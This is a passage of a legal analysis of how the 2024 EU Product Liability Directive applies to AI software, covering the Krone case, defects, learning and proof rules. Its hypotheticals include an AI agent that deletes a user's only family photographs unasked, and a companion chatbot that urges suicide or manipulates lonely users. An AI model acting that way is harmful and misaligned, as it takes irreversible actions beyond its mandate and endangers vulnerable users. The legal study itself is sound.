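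The authors doubt whether *Veedfald* extends that far. The fluid was a separate thing with its own defect, while a ranking algorithm is so bound up with the feed that judging the algorithm may amount to judging the service. They think the Court of Justice might distinguish *Veedfald* or depart from it. They suggest it may matter whether the victim was directly exposed to the risk from that particular software.

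There is still a good argument for extending *Veedfald*. If the platform had bought its moderation system from another firm, that firm would have supplied a product and could be liable for its defects, however deeply the platform had embedded it. If the directive did not cover the same system when built in-house, liability would depend on whether the platform bought or built it. The Court of Justice of the European Communities refused to draw that distinction for the fluid.

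The remaining route is through the app on the user's phone, which is plainly software. The app could not do what people install it for without the feed, so the feed might be a related service and hence a component of the app. A dangerous feed could then make the app defective. The European Law Institute asks whether this argument is too far-fetched, and whether the app would really be the cause of the harm.

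That doubt seems harder to overcome than the one about *Veedfald*. The examples in the directive's recitals involve services that help a product to work, such as traffic data for a navigation system. A social media app, by contrast, exists to give access to the service. If that were enough to make the service a component of the app, almost any digital service could become a component by acquiring an app, and the rule that the directive does not apply to services as such would have little effect.

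### Information and the horseradish recipe

A product can convey harmful information without being defective. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper recommended a poultice of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

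The judges held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The newspaper was only the medium for the advice, which concerned neither its presentation nor its use and so was not one of its inherent characteristics. The reader could still rely on other grounds of liability, such as fault. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, agreed with the decision but noted that the case would be different if a newspaper's ink damaged readers' skin. Mantrov lists Twigg-Flesner's 2021 case note, "The Tale of the Grating Horseradish", among the commentaries that supported the Court. Machnikowski also supported the decision, with some reservations.

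The 2024 directive keeps the exclusion, and its recitals state that information is not a product. A chatbot provider could argue that everything a chatbot produces is information. The European Law Institute shows why this goes too far by imagining the horseradish recipe on a social media platform that has developed its own AI system.

In one version, a member of the public posts the recipe but mistypes eight minutes as eight hours. The system shows the post unchanged to a user looking for a skin treatment. The authors would treat this like print, so the platform is not liable under the directive. In another version, the system writes the recipe itself from various sources and gets the time wrong. Here the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system, because generating the text was the system's own function.

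In the last version, which lies between these two, several people have posted the recipe, most of them with the correct time. Because of its training, however, the system shows only the treatments with the longest times. It wrote none of the content, but its selection causes the injury. The authors again attribute the harm to a function of the system rather than to mere information. This approach would also reduce conflict with the Digital Services Act, which protects platforms that passively host other people's content but does not extend that protection to the platforms' own functions.

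The distinction follows from the reasoning in *Krone*, because a chatbot is meant to produce answers, while a newspaper need not give health advice to be a newspaper. But the distinction will be hard to apply when a system selects content, since the platform's system also chose the post in the version that the authors treat as mere display. A claimant would have to show that the choice was faulty, for example because the system passed over correct versions. A chatbot that finds the faulty recipe online and quotes it word for word would be even harder to classify, because it displays someone else's mistake as part of an answer it generated.

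### An agent that acts with little input

The four criteria work best when a person asks for something and reads the reply, and less well for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Bernard and Hendrix date the rollout of one such agent, OpenAI's Dots in ChatGPT, to about the beginning of October 2026. None of the nine illustrations in the European Law Institute's paper involves such an agent, so the application of the criteria that follows is not the work of Twigg-Flesner or his co-authors.

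Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to keep her digital files in order and gives no further instructions. The agent runs on its provider's servers. Three weeks later, it deletes the only copies of her family photographs to free up storage.

She is the user under the first criterion because she chose the agent. The second weighs against treating her as the user, because she had no say in when the agent would act. The third is unclear because she supplied one sentence and access to her files, and the agent gathered everything else. The fourth doesn't settle the question, since no human checked the deletion before it happened. The criteria are not ranked, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give her choice of the agent.

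Read literally, the criteria make the agent's user look rather like a taxi passenger, who names a destination and leaves the driving to someone else, so the agent would be a service. That result would be hard to defend, because a provider could avoid strict liability for its software by giving users less to do. It would also conflict with the principle that liability follows control, which Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, finds at the base of the directive. Wagner argues that as drivers of self-driving cars become passengers, control over the risk passes to the manufacturer, and liability should pass with it.

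The authors' example of a privately owned self-driving car suggests a solution. The European Law Institute treats the owner as the user and the car as a product, even though the owner does not steer or brake. The car's automatic driving is part of how the product works, not a driving service provided by the manufacturer. On the same reasoning, a court should disregard the agent's own decisions and ask what the user and the provider's staff did. The woman chose the agent and set its task, while the provider's staff did nothing specific to her files. The agent is therefore a product, wherever its server is located.

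The answer would change if the provider sold a managed filing service in which its employees decided when to run the agent and reviewed its proposed deletions. The woman could then claim under the directive only by one of the less certain routes, most plausibly by treating the provider as the manufacturer of software for its own use. If the provider had licensed the agent from another developer, she would have to bring her product liability claim against that developer, and her claim against the provider would depend on her contract or on national negligence law.

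## Proving that a self-learning system was defective and caused harm

Twigg-Flesner and his co-authors regard the companion chatbot that urges suicide as a product, so its provider can be liable as the manufacturer. The user, who survives with severe injuries, still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link. This example assumes that the provider released the chatbot on or after 9 December 2026, the start date of the new rules as corrected by the EU in May. No court has applied these rules yet.

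### Which losses count

Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) limits the right to compensation to three kinds of damage: death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The user's physical injuries qualify. Compensation must cover all resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. National law determines whether the user also gets money for pain and suffering.

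If the chatbot had left its user depressed but physically unharmed, the claim would depend on medical evidence, because psychological harm has to be "medically recognised". According to the recitals, this means that the harm is medically certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. The European Law Institute observes that this requirement may be narrower than some national laws, because anxiety or low mood below that threshold does not count. If the user had died, national law would decide whether the parents could claim for their own losses.

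The directive covers damage to property unless the owner uses the property exclusively for work, and it never covers damage to the defective product itself. The rule for data is stricter, since any professional use of the data rules out a claim, and the directive covers only deletion and corruption. If the chatbot leaked its user's confessions to strangers, the user would have to rely on data protection law instead.

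Twigg-Flesner and his co-authors stress that many harms typical of AI will often fall outside Article 6, including harm from discrimination, manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The recitals state that discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. Coverage therefore depends largely on the kind of damage that results. If a chatbot manipulates a lonely person, for example, the directive covers any resulting self-injury but not savings the person is manipulated into giving away.

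This gap matters more when AI agents handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. An EU customer in that position could not recover the money under the directive, even from the maker of a defective agent.

Wagner defends these limits. He argues that courts have to weigh privacy and dignity against freedom of expression, and that the concept of a defect, which concerns a product's features, gives them no way to do so. Liability for every financial loss would also upset how contracting parties have divided their risks. These are good reasons for caution about chatbots' speech and losses between contracting parties. They are weaker when biased software rejects a job applicant, because the applicant has no contract with its maker and free expression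 is hardly at stake.

### What the public may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so an AI companion is not defective just because it is dull or forgetful. Courts must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, but also the needs of the intended users, and the European Law Institute mentions children, the elderly and other vulnerable groups. On that reasoning, a provider that markets a companion to lonely people should have to take more care over conversations about despair than the provider of a general writing tool.

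A notice telling users not to rely on the chatbot in a crisis would probably not protect the provider from liability. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse.

Courts must also take into account the product's ability to keep learning, the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. If an intruder exploits a security hole and changes the chatbot's instructions so that it encourages self-harm, the hole may itself be the defect. Under Article 13, the intruder's contribution to the harm does not reduce the provider's liability.

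The user does not need to find a fault in the code. Twigg-Flesner and his co-authors read Article 7 as allowing courts to judge software by its behaviour, without comparing it with "correct" code or asking whether its developer could have built it differently. Software may be defective simply because it poses a risk that people can reasonably expect it not to pose. This is especially helpful with machine learning, where harmful behaviour may come from training rather than an identifiable programming mistake.

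However, the same authors caution that defects are the exception in ordinary products, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. Harm alone does not prove a defect, because the public is entitled to a certain level of safety, not perfection. National courts will have to set that level while the technology changes quickly. The Court of Justice can interpret Article 7, but it will not decide whether a particular chatbot is defective.

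A defect in the melanoma app could be hard to prove because even a good app will miss some cancers, and a court would have to decide how many misses are too many. It is unsettled whether the court may decide this by weighing the app's risks against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Wagner considers such weighing unavoidable for design defects and notes that Germany's highest civil court has adopted it, while France's has rejected it for medicines. Twigg-Flesner and his co-authors expect the dispute to continue until the Court of Justice resolves it.

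The chatbot is an easier case under either approach. Its provider might argue that filters strict enough to block every dangerous reply would also stop users from talking about despair. That argument might excuse one ambiguous sentence, but it is a weak defence of a chatbot that strongly recommends suicide.

Article 7 keeps the rule that a product is not defective merely because a better version comes out later, and extends it to updates. If the provider adds a filter a week later, that may still be useful evidence that a better filter was feasible.

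### Faults that develop after release

The authors' example leaves open how the chatbot came to recommend suicide. Suppose it was harmless at launch but learned from months of conversations to echo its users' despair. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to one of the following, provided that it is within the manufacturer's control:

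- a related service;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification of the product.

A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies or authorises a component, authorises a modification, or can send updates. A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers easily meets this definition.

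According to the European Law Institute, a harmful trait acquired through learning typically results from the product's design, and so arises under the manufacturer's control. The ability to learn dangerous behaviour may itself be the defect. In that case, the chatbot was already defective at launch, even though it sent its first harmful message months later. Likewise, under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Also under the recitals, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, which would restart the ten-year limit on claims.

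EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's federation, objected to this treatment of learning in its position paper *European Commission Proposed Product Liability Directive* (2022). It warned that developers would avoid autonomous functions if they were liable for outcomes they could not foresee or control. But the chatbot's provider chose to let it learn from users, and could have monitored or restricted that learning. The objection is stronger when a customer retrains software on their own computers. The maker's liability may then depend on whether it authorised the change or could still send updates.

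A provider may also be liable for failing to update the chatbot. If it discovers that the chatbot has begun to encourage self-harm and leaves it unchanged, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the chatbot was safe at launch. The 2022 ELI Draft would have applied this rule only to updates that safety law required, while the directive refers more broadly to updates "necessary to maintain safety".

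The recitals nevertheless state that the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. Wagner calls this addition a mystery, because a firm that is liable for the consequences of not updating effectively has a duty to update. But under the directive the user can claim only compensation, not the update itself. Owners who negligently fail to install an update may lose some or all of their compensation. This could happen to a phone's owner, but not to the chatbot's user, who has no updates to install.

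Article 11(1)(e) retains the development risk defence, with a change that Twigg-Flesner had suggested in 2021. Courts can now consider what science could have revealed while the manufacturer kept control of the product, as well as when it entered circulation. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer actually knew.

The defence is awkwardly worded, because it refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control. Read literally, it might protect a provider if nobody could have discovered the danger at launch, even if it became discoverable later. The recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, which favours the stricter reading. For a chatbot on its provider's servers, that period would include the day of the injury. Lawsuits such as *Raine* have already publicised the risk that chatbots encourage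 suicide, so the provider would have to show that the particular fault in its chatbot was still undiscoverable.

Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, written in 2024 about the Commission's proposal, argued that lawmakers should drop the defence for AI products or that courts should interpret it very narrowly, because manufacturers could otherwise use the unpredictability of AI to avoid liability. Article 18 partly allows this. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also exclude it for further categories of products if this is proportionate and in the public interest, so a state could try to remove the defence for companion chatbots.

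### Getting evidence and using presumptions

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the injured person, and national law determines how convincing the proof must be. But the provider holds much of the evidence. Under Article 9, a user who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the provider. In the chatbot case, this might include conversation logs, safety tests and complaints from other users.

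The provider may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. The provider can also request evidence, such as medical records that suggest another reason for the suicide attempt. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if the provider built its chatbot on another company's model and the user has not sued that company, access to that company's records depends on national law.

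Disclosure may still not be enough, so Article 10 contains five rebuttable presumptions. The directive does not specify how a defendant can rebut them. The last column lists possible rebuttals in the chatbot case.

| Provision | What the user must show | What the court presumes | How the provider might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The provider failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | Prove by other means that the chatbot was safe enough |
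| Article 10(2)(b) | The chatbot breaches a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Prove that it was safe enough despite the breach |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the injury | Defect | Prove that the reply resulted from unforeseeable tampering by the user |
| Article 10(3) | The chatbot is defective and the injury is typical of that defect | Causal link | Prove that the attempt had another cause |
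| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty or likelihood, or disprove the presumed fact |

The presumption for breaches of safety law resembles one in the 2022 ELI Draft. It depends on whether the broken rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In Wagner's example, a diesel car that breaks emissions rules is later involved in a crash. The breach does not make the car defective for a crash claim, because emissions rules do not exist to prevent collisions. The recitals do, however, expressly apply the presumption to products that lack a legally required means of recording their operation.

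The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. The European Law Institute cites the rule on obvious malfunctions as Article 10(1)(c), but in the official text it is Article 10(2)(c). Twigg-Flesner and his co-authors point out that the rule helps only if people already have some idea of what the product should never do. A system that urges suicide meets that condition much better than one that misses a melanoma. Before the rule applies, the user must also show that the malfunction caused the injury, which may be the hardest part of the case.

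The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult is probably the most useful one for people harmed by AI. According to the recitals, a claimant must give arguments for the difficulty but need not prove it or explain how the AI system works. The directive requires courts to presume a defect or causal link once the conditions are met, although the European Law Institute describes the rule as allowing them to do so. Courts still have considerable freedom in deciding what counts as "excessive" and "likely".

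### The user's own act

Any harm the chatbot caused was indirect, because the user read its messages and then acted, perhaps also influenced by bullying from other people. Twigg-Flesner and his co-authors treat whether the chatbot caused the harm as a question for national law. A court would first ask whether the attempt would have happened without the messages. It would then apply its country's legal test of causation, which may require the harm to be a foreseeable or sufficiently direct result of the defect.

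The presumptions may help with only the first of these questions, because the recitals describe them as presumptions of fact. A court could presume that the messages contributed to the attempt and still hold that the user's decision broke the causal link under national law. The presumption for typical harm also relies mainly on similar cases, which will be few at first.

In a 2017 case about a vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur, the Court of Justice held that national rules must not undermine the effectiveness of the liability system. A rule that every decision by a user breaks the causal link would be difficult to reconcile with that judgment, because people could hardly ever claim for injuries caused by software that advises them.

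A 2020 study co-written by Wendehorst and cited by the European Law Institute offers a better approach, treating people's foreseeable reactions to software as part of how the software operates. A despairing person may well follow the advice of a companion they trust, so on this view the user's act would not by itself defeat the claim.

Article 13 deals with shared responsibility once a court has accepted the causal link. Bullies' contribution to the harm does not reduce the provider's liability, but the user's own fault may reduce or eliminate it. National courts would have to decide whether a suicide attempt can count as fault. It would be inconsistent to require greater safety because the intended users are vulnerable and then reduce their compensation for an act that resulted from that vulnerability.

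### Two criticisms of the proof rules

Each presumption has conditions. If the provider withholds evidence, the court presumes a defect only if the chatbot's user has made the claim plausible. The user must also prove the causal link or meet the conditions for presuming it. EFPIA therefore overstated the effect when it argued that the presumptions in the Commission's proposal amounted to a "de facto reversal" of the burden of proof. It said that defendants would have to prove a negative and that a claimant might win after showing only harm.

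In one respect, though, the final directive is harsher on manufacturers than the proposal EFPIA criticised. When proof was excessively difficult, the proposal would also have required claimants to show that the product had contributed to the damage. The directive does not list this as a separate condition.

EFPIA also feared that firms would settle weak claims because disclosure would cost more than settling. It wanted to limit disclosure to information that producers had readily available, whereas the directive's recitals include documents that the defendant has to compile. Requiring a plausible claim should stop some speculative lawsuits, but a small developer could still face heavy costs before a court examines the merits.

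Bertolini (2025) makes the opposite criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Few people brought claims under the 1985 directive, and fewer succeeded. Bertolini argues that disclosure and presumptions do not remove the underlying limits, because liability still requires a safety defect and manufacturers still have the development risk defence. Bertolini proposes strict liability for high-risk AI, without proof of a defect. A single operator, who controls the system and benefits from it, would be liable.

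Bertolini's proposal would save the chatbot's user from arguing over what the public may expect, if the law classed companion chatbots as high-risk. It would also make clear whom to sue. But the operator would still be liable only for harm that the chatbot caused, so the user would face the same dispute over their own decision to act.
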